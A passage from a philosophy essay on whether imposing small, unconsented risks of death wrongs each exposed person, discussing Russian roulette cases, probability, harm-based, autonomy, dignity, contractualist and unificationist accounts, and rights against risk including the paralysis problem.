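# Exposing People to Small Risks of Death Without Their Consent: Is Justification Owed to Each?

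## Small risks of death imposed on outsiders

The ethics of risk imposition concerns actions that might kill or injure someone other than the person who acts. Drivers might hit pedestrians, aircraft might crash into houses, and chemical plants might leak into nearby towns. The people in danger usually haven't consented to the risk, and some don't benefit from the activity that creates it. Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, argues that such risks are distinctive of modern life. People have always lived with disease and natural disaster, but the typical dangers of an industrial society are ones that people create for one another, and so they call for moral assessment. Some philosophers ask only whether an activity does more good than harm overall, while others hold that whoever creates the danger must be able to justify it to each person who faces it.

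Much of the literature starts from Russian roulette. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who puts a bullet into one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. The sleeper feels no fear and, we can add, never learns what happened. If the revolver has six chambers, the sleeper faced about a one-in-six chance of death.

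A sober driver who passes a pedestrian within the speed limit on an ordinary street might also kill him, since a tyre could burst or her attention could lapse. Suppose she passes safely and he doesn't notice the car. Nobody is hurt or upset in either case, yet almost everyone condemns the shooter and almost nobody condemns the driver. The cases differ in the chance of death, the usefulness of the activity, the agent's attitude to the danger, and how likely the pedestrian is to benefit from living in a world with cars. Much of the disagreement is about which of these differences matter.

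### Three claims about exposure

Someone who condemns the shooter may have any of three claims in mind.

1. Imposing a risk of death on another person always calls for justification.
2. Whoever imposes the risk owes that justification to each exposed person, and not only to society as a whole.
3. Exposure without such a justification wrongs each of those people, even if it hurts none of them.

To impose a risk on someone is to act so that they face a chance of harm they would not otherwise have faced. The definition makes this comparison because everyone already faces some risk of death. As Smith notes, a man's neighbour might die in a fire whether or not the man makes toast, so the risk he imposes by using his toaster is only the risk of a death that results from making toast. Smith puts that risk at around one in billions. Because the first claim includes the word "always", it applies even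 to a risk this small.

A risk is pure if it never results in the harm risked and causes no fear or other loss. The sleeper's risk was pure, but it would not have been if he had woken at the click of the trigger and slept badly for a month. Philosophers use pure cases to isolate the risk from its effects. As Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains in its discussion of an earlier article by Oberdiek, if risking is wrong in itself, the explanation cannot lie in an injury that never happened or in the victim's distress.

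A third party, or outsider, is someone exposed to a risk who has no contract or other dealings with whoever creates it. The pedestrian is an outsider to the driver, unlike a paying passenger.

The question depends mostly on the distinction between acting wrongly and wronging someone. A person acts wrongly by doing what they ought not to do, and wrongs someone by failing to give that particular individual what they owe them, which gives the individual a grievance. Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, imagines the roulette case between two housemates and suggests that the target, if she found out, would feel wronged rather than merely think that her housemate had acted wrongly. Wronging is also distinct from harming, which on the usual account means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, treats "is a risk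 of harm a wrong?" and "is a risk of harm a harm?" as separate questions.

Finally, an act is pro tanto wrong if it is wrong unless the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. The claim that imposing a risk of death always calls for justification means that imposing one is always pro tanto wrong, which still allows driving, and perhaps making toast, when the reasons for doing so are strong enough.

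### Accepting the need for justification without a debt to each person

Imagine a safety official who judges every activity by adding up everyone's expected gains and losses. She agrees that the shooter needs a justification and has none, because he created a one-in-six chance of a death for nothing of value. She agrees that the driver needs one too, and thinks the usefulness of road transport provides it. But this justification depends only on the totals. If the driver owes it to anyone, it is to the public at large, and the pedestrian has no more standing to demand it than a stranger in another city. The official therefore accepts that risks of death always call for justification, but denies that anyone owes it to each exposed person or that the shooter wronged the sleeper in particular.

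Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, offer cases in which an act is seriously wrong but wrongs nobody, though none of the cases is about risk. In one, Alma chooses between conserving resources and depleting them. Depletion raises the quality of life slightly for a century and lowers it a great deal several centuries later. Her choice also affects who will be born, so the people who live in the depleted future would not have existed had she conserved, and their lives are still worth living. None of them can complain that Alma made them worse off. Bowen and Goodrich take it that she ought to conserve, and conclude that if she depletes the resources, she acts impermissibly but wrongs no one.

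Unlike the people in Alma's distant future, the sleeper in the roulette case exists whatever the shooter does, and the gun is pointed at him, so it is much more natural to think that he has a grievance. Alma's case therefore gives no direct reason to think that the shooter wrongs nobody, but it does mean that we need an argument to get from "this was wrong" to "this wronged him."

Smith offers some evidence for that further step, which he treats as defeasible. He lists several signs that the shooter infringed one of the sleeper's rights: no amount of pleasure could justify the act, the sleeper or a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could legitimately punish it. The sign about force is weaker than it looks if Bowen and Goodrich are correct. They argue that people may become liable to defensive harm (that is, lose their usual protection against it) by acting impermissibly,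 even where they would wrong no one. They think we could harm Alma to some degree to stop her from depleting. On that view, the permission to knock the gun out of the shooter's hand shows that he lacked a justification, but not that he owed one to the sleeper.

The amount of force that is permissible may be better evidence that the sleeper is wronged. In another of Bowen and Goodrich's cases, a man validly consents to being killed so that a bystander will avoid ten hours of migraine. They judge that a rescuer could use some force against the killer but could not kill him, partly because the victim's consent means he would not be wronged. Smith thinks that even extreme force would be permissible against the man playing roulette. If both judgements are sound, something in the roulette case justifies the extra force, and a plausible explanation is that the sleeper is wronged. However, the argument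 rests on intuitions about unusual cases, and the official could reply that the two acts differ in other ways.

Someone who owes each person a justification does not necessarily wrong each person who does not get one. Suppose that a driver owes every pedestrian a justification for endangering them. If it is due at the moment of exposure, then driving without one already wrongs each pedestrian, by the definition of wronging. But someone might hold that it is due only if the car hits somebody. On that view, a reckless driver who gets home without incident has wronged no one. However, anyone who thinks that unjustified exposure wrongs each exposed person must also think that the risk-taker owed each of them something.

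Moral philosophers came to these questions fairly late. Placani and Broadhead observe in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* that ethical theories traditionally dealt with actions whose outcomes were certain. Robert Nozick raised the problem of risk for theories of individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks", in her 1986 collection *Rights, Restitution, and Risk*, became the standard treatment of pure risk for later writers. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) set out contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. A good deal of recent work is about how contractualism should handle people who may or may not come to harm.

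### Two kinds of probability

"A one-in-six chance of death" can refer to an evidence-relative probability or an objective chance. The evidence-relative probability of an outcome is how likely it is given the evidence available to the person acting. Its objective chance is how likely it is in fact, regardless of what anyone knows. Placani and Broadhead draw a similar line between subjective interpretations, which treat probability as a degree of belief that evidence may constrain, and objective interpretations, which usually treat it as a frequency in some population.

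Objective chance and evidence-relative probability differ in the roulette case. Once the cylinder stops spinning, the bullet either lines up with the barrel or does not. If the sleeper survived, the bullet was not lined up, so the objective chance of a shot was arguably zero when the shooter pulled the trigger. On the shooter's evidence, the probability was still one in six. A theory based only on objective chance therefore has trouble explaining what was wrong with pulling the trigger, unless it counts the spin as part of the same act. Evidence-relative probability avoids this difficulty and is the only kind a person can use when deciding what to do. Its drawback is that it varies with what the agent happens to know.

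The driver belongs to many classes, including all drivers, drivers on wet roads and drivers over seventy. The frequency of fatal accidents differs between these classes, and it is unclear which frequency gives the driver's risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Placani and Broadhead report that it has no established solution. Sometimes no useful record exists. Decision theorists call such cases "uncertainty" and use "risk" only when the probabilities are known.

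### From individual risk to expected deaths

Suppose that *n* people each face a chance *p* of death. The expected number of deaths is *np*. Each person survives with probability 1 − *p*. If the risks are independent, meaning that one person's death makes no other death more or less likely, everyone survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People exposed | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
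|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the sleeper) | 1 in 6 | 0.17 | 16.7% |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in a million | 10 | 99.995% |

With a million people at one in a million each, one expected death does not mean that exactly one person will die. There is a 37% chance that nobody does, a 37% chance of exactly one death and a 26% chance of two or more. (Smith, who uses the same numbers for people living downstream of a chemical dump, gives about 64% for at least one victim; the exact figure is slightly lower.)

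Each member of that million faces a risk about 167,000 times smaller than the sleeper's, but the expected number of deaths is six times higher than in the roulette case. An official who looks only at total expected deaths will therefore judge exposing the million to be worse, other things being equal, while someone who looks at the risk to each person will judge roulette to be far worse.

Whether the risks are independent affects the chance that anyone dies but not the expected number of deaths. If a single explosion would kill either all one million people or nobody, the expected number of deaths is still one, but the chance that anyone dies falls to one in a million.

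### How small is small?

The US road safety agency counted about 42,500 road deaths in 2022 in a population of some 333 million, a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 7,800 for the average resident. About 7,500 of the dead were pedestrians, or 1 in every 44,000 residents. Roads in Great Britain are considerably safer, with about 1,600 deaths in 2023, or 1 in 41,000 residents. Lightning kills around twenty Americans in a typical year, fewer than one in every ten million. These figures are averages, and someone who walks home along an unlit highway every night faces a much higher risk than the average pedestrian.

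The risk from a single drive is far smaller. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, which works out to about one pedestrian death per 425 million miles. A driver who covers an average mile thus has about a 1 in 425 million chance of killing a pedestrian, while the man with the revolver created a chance about 70 million times greater. The driver's risk to any one pedestrian she passes is usually smaller still.

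In its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive used a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million as a guideline for what is broadly acceptable. It set the limit of tolerable risk at 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose a risk in the wider interest of society. If everyone in Great Britain faced a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the expected toll would be about 66 deaths a year.

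## Whether a risk that harms no one wrongs anyone

In the roulette case the sleeper wakes up unhurt and never hears about the revolver. Most people would still say that the shooter wronged him, but there is a short argument against saying so:

1. To wrong a person is to set back that person's interests.
2. A pure risk sets back nobody's interests.
3. Therefore, imposing a pure risk wrongs nobody.

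The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the sleeper has a grievance must reject at least one of them. The talk of interests comes from Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to a legitimate interest. He distinguished ulterior interests, such as having a family or becoming famous, from welfare interests, such as life, health and some freedom from coercion, which people need whatever their other aims.

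Feinberg thought that very few wrongs do no harm. Placani illustrates this with a broken promise that happens to leave the promisee better off but still sets back her interest in deciding for herself how her future will go. If Feinberg was right about such cases, the first premise is close to true, and anyone defending the sleeper should dispute the second.

### Whether facing a risk is already a harm

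If a risk were itself a harm, the sleeper's grievance would be easy to explain, because he would have suffered a loss. As Rowe (2021) points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, many people think wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed, so many more people would have a claim to it if risks were harms.

Claire Finkelstein defended this view in her 2003 article "Is Risk a Harm?". She distinguished outcome harm, the injury or death that a risk threatens, from risk harm, which a person suffers merely by facing the risk. On her account, imposing an unwanted risk on people leaves them worse off because it frustrates their preference not to face it. In one of her cases, passengers fly in a plane whose engine someone has neglected to repair. They would rather be among those who fly in sound planes, so the neglect harms them even if they land safely and never learn about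 the engine. The sleeper would likewise rather not have a revolver pointed at his head, so he counts as harmed although he slept through it.

Kritika Maheshwari raised several difficulties for this account in 2021. If people prefer to face no risk at all, almost every ordinary act, even making toast, harms somebody. If only some risks count, the account implies that the risk of flying in a dangerous plane doesn't harm a baby, who has no preferences about the plane's safety, or a thrill-seeker who enjoys such flights. The account also faces the reference class problem. A passenger might have a 50% chance of death as someone flying in a defective plane and a 5% chance as someone flying on a Thursday. If he objects to a 50% chance but not to a 5% chance, then whether the flight harms him depends on which description we choose, whereas a broken leg is an injury however we describe the fall that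 caused it.

Theories that count an unsatisfied preference as a loss usually measure the loss by how strong the preference is and how long it goes unsatisfied. If the preference that matters is simply the preference not to get hurt, an hour at a 1% risk would be as bad for someone as an hour at a 50% risk, because the strength of the preference and the time are the same.

Rowe asks when a risk is supposed to harm the person exposed to it. In his example, Beth connects a gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls. The gun points at Adam, who is sitting unaware on a park bench, and it will fire if the machine draws ball 13. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine, and the outcome is settled once a ball is drawn, so the risk could harm Adam only while the balls are tumbling. Suppose someone who knows every cause at work correctly predicts that the machine will not draw ball 13. A guardian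 who cared only about Adam's interests and knew of this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, but she would have a reason to pay if the tumbling balls were already harming him.

Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the example depends on treating an objective chance as a frequency. He takes an objective chance to be the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have if she knew as much about the relevant facts as anyone could. Facts outside anyone's mind determine this number, much as they determine the temperature. Just as hot weather can make it unsafe to go for a run, an undiscovered heart condition can set back a woman's interest in safety even if it never troubles her. If a perfect prediction is possible in the lottery machine example, the ideal reasoner is certain that the gun won't fire, so Adam's chance of death is zero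 and the example no longer contains a risk that fails to harm.

This reply may save the general claim that some pure risks are harms, but it is less clear that it shows the sleeper was harmed. If someone could have known where the bullet was, then on Stefánsson's definition the sleeper faced no objective risk when the shooter pulled the trigger. Stefánsson holds that pure risks can be harms even in a deterministic world, where earlier causes settle everything that happens. That claim seems to require some limit on what even an ideal reasoner could find out.

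### Lost options and injured dignity

Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people harms them by reducing their autonomy. He follows Joseph Raz, who held that autonomous people shape their own lives and need an adequate range of acceptable options to choose from. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path, which takes away the option of walking there safely, whether or not anyone tries to. In another of his examples, a bullet passes just beside your head without your noticing. It doesn't hurt you, but it would have killed you if you had been one step to the left, and he thinks it really did restrict your freedom to move safely.

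A Jotwell reviewer of the 2012 article in which Oberdiek develops this idea objects that "limiting options" is doubly metaphorical here. Some pure risks leave a person with as many choices as before and only make a bad result more likely. If autonomy instead falls when someone's plans become more likely to fail, it is hard to say what a person has lost when the plans succeed. The reviewer imagines a diner who doesn't notice someone aim a revolver at him and pull the trigger on an empty chamber. The diner finishes his dinner as planned, and his options afterwards are the same as before. It is even harder to say what the sleeper lost, because he wasn't choosing anything at the time.

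Even when a risk does remove options, the number it removes is a poor guide to how serious the risk is. In a 2018 Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons compares two threats to a man who intends to stay in his chair. One is a shot that will kill him only if he sits perfectly still, which removes a single option. The other is a contraption that will kill him if he moves at all, which removes every option but one. On the autonomy account the contraption should be much worse, yet the shot is far more likely to kill him. Simons also describes a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient that might cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The sponge makes none of the patient's choices more dangerous than the others, so the wrong can't lie in making some of them unsafe.

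Placani adds the case of someone who fires at a person in a coma. The victim had no options to lose, yet the shot seems no less wrong. Placani doesn't deny that risks sometimes restrict autonomy, but she thinks the victim of an attempted murder would complain about the attempt on her life and would hardly mention losing an option such as stepping to the left.

Very small risks are a particular problem for the autonomy account. Oberdiek holds that a risk takes away a safe option because it makes harm possible, whatever the probability. Maheshwari objected in 2021 that a trap outside someone's door would then reduce that person's autonomy just as much if it worked one time in two hundred as if it worked one time in two. The same reasoning applies to a one-in-a-million risk, so either tiny risks are as harmful as large ones or something other than the lost option makes large risks worse.

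A further objection to Oberdiek's account concerns the kind of probability he uses. He measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. Rowe describes another case in which Beth loads a six-shooter with what she reasonably believes is one live bullet, aims at Adam and pulls the trigger. In fact the round is a blank. On Beth's evidence there was a one-in-six chance of killing Adam, but he was never in danger, and her estimate can't take anything away from him. Parr and Slavny make the same point against the autonomy account in *What's Wrong with Risk?* (2019). A trap is different because it is physically on the path. If Adam noticed the gun, he might be frightened and leave the bench, but then his fear would be the harm.

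The objection is strong against any view on which the agent's evidence determines how much harm the victim suffers, but it doesn't show that Beth did nothing to Adam. Rowe thinks her conduct was wrong even though it was harmless. Any theory on which she wronged Adam needs a basis other than the objective chance of his death.

Placani argues that people have an interest in dignity, meaning an interest in having others treat them as moral equals. Someone who makes another person a target immediately sets back that interest, whether or not the attack succeeds and whether or not the target finds out. Placani limits her argument to risks imposed without consent and with intent to harm. She contrasts these with the conduct of Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag race course to make the race more exciting. Martin deliberately makes the race more dangerous, but he would be devastated if someone were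 injured. A man who plays roulette for the thrill and hopes the chamber is empty is closer to Martin than to an assassin. Placani allows that reckless and negligent acts may also injure dignity, but she does not try to determine which ones do.

Rowe replies that a person can be insulted in this way without being put at risk. When Beth fires the blank, she treats Adam's life as hers to gamble with, so she affronts his dignity just as much as if the bullet had been real. The way she treats him therefore injures his dignity, and the chance of his death adds nothing to that injury. Another problem is that Placani derives the injury from the wrong, arguing first that aiming at harm is wrong and then that the victim is worse off for having suffered this kind of wrong. Someone who doubts that the shooter wronged the sleeper will therefore also doubt that he injured the sleeper's dignity. The account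 also barely applies to most risks of one in a million, because people who impose such risks, like the manager of a chemical plant who would be horrified by a leak, usually aren't aiming to harm anyone.

Heidi Hurd doubts that a risk can itself be a wrong. In "The Deontology of Negligence" (1996), she argued that the idea is circular, because a risk must be a risk of something, and if that something is a wrong, the risk of it can't be the wrong we are trying to identify. Placani answers by separating the harm done in risking from the harm risked. On this view, the shooter injures the sleeper's dignity when he pulls the trigger, which is a different harm from the death that might follow. This removes the circularity, but it helps only if we can independently identify a harm that occurs at the time of the risk, and that is difficult in the sleeper's case. A sceptic like Hurd can also still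 call the shooter culpable for being willing to risk the sleeper's life, while denying that the sleeper has a grievance.

Some philosophers who think that risking can be wrong also deny that it harms anyone. According to Placani, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry holds that a risk of harm may be a wrong but is never a harm. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that risks are either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of the cases in which they matter morally, so their moral importance must come from something else. Maheshwari concluded in 2021 that risk harms people only through effects such as fear, anxiety and costly precautions. Even then, she noted, the risk isn't always the cause. Someone facing a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury may panic because he thinks it is one in two. Since a pure risk has no such effects, her conclusion supports the second premise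 of the argument against the sleeper.

### Wronging without harming

The first premise is easier to attack. In an example of Arthur Ripstein's, a man lets himself into your house while you are away, naps in your bed and leaves everything exactly as he found it. You never learn about it and lose nothing, but he seems to have wronged you. Someone who accepts the first premise could reply, in Feinberg's spirit, that the intruder set back your interest in controlling who enters your home. But if people have interests in how others treat them, regardless of the consequences, then the sleeper in the shooting case may have an interest in others' not gambling with his life, which the shooter set back. The argument thus depends on a shift in the meaning of "interests". The first premise is plausible if the word includes interests of this kind, and the second is plausible only if it excludes them.

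This leaves open what the shooter did to the sleeper, if not harm him. Rahul Kumar offers a contractualist answer. In Rowe's summary, one person wrongs another when he fails to treat her as someone with the standing to be owed a justification. Kumar also describes wronging someone as frustrating a legitimate expectation about how one will behave. On this account, roughly, each of us may expect others to act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and anybody could reasonably reject a principle that let people play roulette on sleepers for fun. By playing anyway, the shooter treats the sleeper as someone to whom he owes no justification. He wrongs the sleeper as soon as he pulls the trigger, even if the chamber is empty or the bullet is a blank, because the sleeper had a claim on how the shooter behaved and the shooter ignored it.

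On this account the grievance belongs to the sleeper, which fits some of our ordinary reactions. If the shooter confesses years later, he should apologise to the man he aimed at, and no bystander can forgive him on that man's behalf. A sceptic could say the apology is for the shooter's contempt, but contempt for someone's claim to a justification is close to what Kumar means by wronging.

However, Kumar's account won't persuade anyone who denies that we owe such justifications. The safety official could agree that this is what wronging someone would be, but hold that nobody ever wrongs anyone in this way. The account explains how exposure could wrong each person if the agent owes each of them a justification, but it doesn't show that the agent owes them one.

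Kumar's account also has no minimum probability. A driver who breaks a principle that pedestrians can't reasonably reject wrongs everyone she endangers, even if each faces a chance of only one in a million, but she wrongs none of them if she follows such a principle. Whether a risk wrongs anyone therefore depends on which principles people can reasonably reject, a question Kumar takes up for commercial aviation. Suppose a plant manager skips a required inspection, exposing each of a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death. If that breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject, he has wronged all of them, although there may well be no deaths. The account doesn't imply, however, that each of them has as serious a complaint as the sleeper.

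Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the risk-taker wrongs the person exposed by exercising a dominating kind of power over him. Domination is a concept from republican political theory, where a person dominates others if he can interfere in their lives as he pleases without having to answer to them. Even a slave with a kind master is dominated, because he lives at the master's mercy. This account fits the sleeper well, since domination doesn't require an injury and the victim may be unaware of it. It also gives the sleeper a grievance of his own, because he is the one in the shooter's power.

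On this view, domination depends more on who controls a risk than on how large it is. A company that could release a toxic gas whenever it liked, with no regulator to stop it, would dominate its neighbours even if each release carried a one-in-a-million risk. Drivers who must obey traffic laws that pedestrians help to make might not dominate those pedestrians at all, even though the risk over a year is greater. Many people do object to small risks for this sort of reason. But the shooter had the sleeper in his power from the moment he stood over the bed with a loaded gun. If that power is what wrongs the sleeper, we still need to explain why pulling the trigger is worse than putting the gun away, and why loading five bullets is worse than loading one.

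### Deriving the wrong of risking from the wrong of killing

The obvious explanation of why the shooter acted wrongly is that he could have killed the man. This explanation doesn't mention preferences, options or dignity. In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) calls theories "isolationist" if they look for something wrong with risking apart from the wrongness of what the agent risks doing. "Unificationist" theories explain the wrong of risking a death by the wrong of killing. She points out that when two risks are equally likely, it is usually worse to impose the one that threatens the more serious wrong. Imposing a one-in-six chance of death is worse than imposing a one-in-six chance of a broken finger, as we should expect if the wrong of risking comes from the wrong risked.

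Parr and Slavny defend a theory of this kind. They observe that if an act is wrong, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, whatever makes the act wrong. Their "Separation Objection", set out in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, is that the harm and autonomy accounts miss this connection. Their "Determinism Objection" is that neither account can explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world. If earlier causes ensured that the gun wouldn't fire, it is hard to see how the sleeper was harmed or lost an option.

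Parr and Slavny call their alternative the Buck-Passing Account. It starts with the facts that would make killing the sleeper wrong, such as that he would lose the rest of his life and that the killer would violate his right not to be killed. They argue that pulling the trigger is wrong because it makes these facts more likely to come about. Since the account explains the wrong of imposing the risk by whatever makes killing wrong, no separate harm has to occur when the risk is imposed. They conclude that people who take such risks act wrongly "when they cast the dice", even if no one is killed.

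Maheshwari accepts the general approach but thinks this version leaves out some cases. Suppose a killing is wrong partly because of the killer's intention, and the shooter pulls the trigger because he wants the sleeper dead. He already intends to kill, and that intention counts directly against pulling the trigger, even though pulling it doesn't make him more likely to have the intention. Contractualism presents a similar problem. If nobody could reasonably reject a principle against playing roulette on sleepers, the shooter breaks that principle outright rather than merely raising the probability of breaking it.

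She also objects that the Buck-Passing Account comes close to repeating the question. To risk killing someone is just to make it more likely that one will kill him. If we ask why taking that risk is wrong, answering that it raises the probability of a wrongful killing may only describe the risk again.

Her own "Simple Account" appeals instead to a general moral fact. On this account, when it is wrong to risk killing someone, it is wrong because killing is pro tanto wrong. She calls this connection grounding, meaning that one fact holds in virtue of another without being caused by it. The wrongness of killing does not depend in turn on the wrongness of risking it.

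Judith Jarvis Thomson had suggested a reason to doubt that this could work. If the chamber is empty, the shooter doesn't harm the sleeper, so harm to the sleeper can't explain why the shooter's act is wrong. Maheshwari agrees that, since the gun didn't fire, there is no fact about a particular killing that could explain it. But Maheshwari replies that the general fact that killing is wrong holds whether or not anyone dies, and it can explain why the shooter shouldn't have taken the risk. It also explains cases like Beth's blank, where the gun could not have hurt Adam. Killing him would have been wrong, and on her evidence Beth was risking it.

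Despite these objections, Maheshwari's account overlaps with Parr and Slavny's. She thinks that particular wrong-making facts still matter, and that in some cases Parr and Slavny's explanation will be the right one. The main difference is that they always explain the wrong by the increased probability of such facts, while she also allows facts that already hold, including general moral ones, to explain it.

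This matters when the risk is very small. Killing is wrong whether the risk of death is one in six or one in a million, so that general fact can't by itself explain why Russian roulette is so much worse than making toast. Maheshwari accepts that the size of the risk matters too. She notes that we may give food to a starving person despite a slight chance that it will make him ill, though not if we know that it will. The Buck-Passing Account includes the size of the risk from the start. If the reason against an act weakens in proportion to the probability of death, the reason against imposing a one-in-a-million risk on someone is a millionth as strong as the reason against killing him. Neither account requires strict proportion, but something like it would explain why small benefits usually justify tiny risks.

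The safety official could accept either account and still deny that she owes a justification to any of the people exposed. Killing someone normally wrongs that person in particular, but other obligations suggest that we can't simply infer the same about risking someone's death. Suppose Anna has promised to drive Ben to hospital on Friday morning. On Thursday night she drinks so much that she has a one-in-six chance of oversleeping, but she wakes up sober and on time and drives him there. She was irresponsible to take that chance, but Ben got what she had promised him, and it isn't obvious that she owes him an apology. Similarly, the shooter owed it to the sleeper not to kill him, and he didn't kill him. If the sleeper still has a grievance, the shooter must also have owed it to him not to risk killing him.

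## A right not to be put at risk

The sleeper's grievance would be easy to explain if he had a right that the shooter not endanger him. A right belongs to a particular person, so the shooter would have owed it to the sleeper, rather than to society in general, not to pull the trigger. The Risk Thesis is the claim that each person has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm, where "harm" means death or physical injury. If it is true, the safety official owes a justification to each person she endangers, as well as to the public, because each of them holds a right against her that she acted against.

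One argument for such a right starts from the right not to be harmed. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) imagines a toxin that makes a quarter of the adults who breathe it severely ill. Nobody can tell in advance which ones, so we have to assume that releasing the toxin endangers them all. Each has a claim that others not make her ill, and whoever releases the toxin makes it more likely that someone will act against that claim. Steigleder concludes that, from the standpoint of the people affected, a right not to be harmed includes a right not to be put at risk of harm. This doesn't quite answer the worry about Anna, who risked breaking her promise to Ben but kept it, because making yourself more likely to fail in one duty doesn't obviously breach a further duty.

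McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues for a right not to be put at risk on the grounds that it would explain facts about consent, self-defence and punishment. For example, researchers may not expose someone to high levels of radiation unless she consents. If they try to do so anyway, she may use force to stop them, within limits, and the state may punish them. Rights typically explain such facts, so McCarthy thinks it would be surprising if they had no bearing on risk. He notes that people may not use force to prevent rudeness, even when the rudeness is wrong, and suggests that force is permissible only against someone who is wrongly infringing a right. Bowen and Goodrich's cases, in which people may use some force against a wrongdoer who wrongs nobody, count against this suggestion.

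### The problem of paralysis

When a man makes toast, there is a tiny chance that he will start a fire that kills his neighbour. On the Risk Thesis he infringes the neighbour's right every time he presses the lever. He does the same when he lights the stove or cycles to work, and the argument quickly becomes absurd:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm.
2. Almost everything we do exposes someone to some risk of harm.
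3. It is always wrong to infringe a right.
4. Therefore, almost everything we do is wrong.

Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Nozick raised it in 1974, and his own theory was especially vulnerable to it because he treated rights as nearly absolute. According to Lisa Hecht's project description at Stockholm University, *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, he considered either banning all risky acts or allowing them and compensating anyone who got hurt. Hecht finds neither solution entirely satisfactory. Dennis McKerlie concluded in 1986 that a theory of rights cannot deal adequately with risk at all. The debate has since extended to climate change, where almost everyone's emissions add slightly to the dangers other people face. Utrecht University's page *Dr. Richard Endörfer* lists his 2025 article "Human Rights Against Climate Risks and the Problem of Paralysis".

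Defenders of a right against risk can avoid the problem of paralysis by restricting the right to high risks, which changes the first premise, or by denying that infringing a right is always wrong, which rejects the third. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) argues that both strategies have serious practical problems. He thinks paralysis seems to rule out such a right unless someone can say where the morally relevant threshold lies.

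### Restricting the right to high risks

On the threshold version, we have a right only against risks above a certain size. Thomson rejected this idea in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), partly because any such line would be vague. Regulators do use thresholds, such as the Health and Safety Executive's guideline of one in a million a year, but a figure that is useful to inspectors need not mark the point at which a right begins. Suppose, as Smith does for the sake of argument, that the threshold is 1 in 500,000. The risk in Toast is far below it and the risk in ordinary Russian roulette is far above it, so the proposal gets both cases right.

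Smith's counterexample to the threshold version is a game of roulette with 100,000 revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. The player picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeper and pulls the trigger. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing him is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold. That version implies that the player infringes no right, yet the act still seems outrageous. Smith finds the same signs of an infringed right here as in ordinary roulette.

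Lowering the threshold to one in a million would still permit a game played with 200,000 revolvers. With a billion revolvers, the chance of death is one in six billion, which may be lower than the risk from a toaster. A threshold low enough to rule out every version of the game would therefore also rule out making toast. If even the billion-revolver game infringes the sleeper's right and making toast doesn't infringe the neighbour's, probability alone can't explain the difference.

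In McCarthy's counterexample, adapted from one of McKerlie's, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, he puts one neighbour at risk. If he pours it into a river, he exposes a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million risk each. McCarthy put the neighbour's risk at 1 in 100,000, and Smith raises it to 1 in 1,000. On Smith's figures, the expected number of victims is 0.001 for the pond and 1 for the river. The chance of at least one victim is 0.1% for the pond and, if the risks downstream are independent, about 63% for the river.

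If the threshold is 1 in 500,000, dumping the chemical in the pond infringes the neighbour's right, but pouring it into the river infringes nobody's. So, other things being equal, the man should choose the river, even though he can expect to harm a thousand times as many people. McKerlie thought any theory based on individual rights would favour spreading risks thinly in this way. The only solution he saw was to give rights to groups, which doesn't fit well with the idea that rights protect individuals.

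A defender of the threshold could reply that rights aren't the only moral reasons, and that polluting the river is wrong because of the expected harm. This is consistent, but it concedes a lot to the safety official. The polluter would owe a justification to the one neighbour by the pond but not to any of the million people downstream, however many of them he could expect to hurt. Nor would most people who live under flight paths or near chemical plants be owed one, since the risk to each is small.

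### Infringing a right without violating it

McCarthy keeps the right against every risk but denies that rights are absolute. In his example, you are away and I suddenly need a little of a drug that you own and have plenty of. I will die without it, and there is no time to reach you. I may take it, but I must compensate you afterwards. I would have no such duty if the drug had never been yours, so I must have acted against your right even though I was justified. In Thomson's terms, I *infringed* your right but did not *violate* it, because violating a right means infringing it without sufficient justification.

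Someone who thinks rights are absolute could say that you had only a right that I not take the drug *impermissibly*. McCarthy replies that such a right explains nothing, because we would have to know whether taking the drug was permissible before we could tell whether I had infringed the right.

To explain when an infringement is justified, McCarthy borrows Thomson's idea of a trade-off, in which the good that comes of the infringement must sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person whose right it is. The good must probably be much greater than the burden. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm, a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm and a certain harm of one unit are equal burdens. He allows that some burdens may be so heavy that no amount of good would justify imposing them.

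We can get a rough sense of these burdens by assuming that each person at risk would otherwise live another forty years and that every harm is a death.

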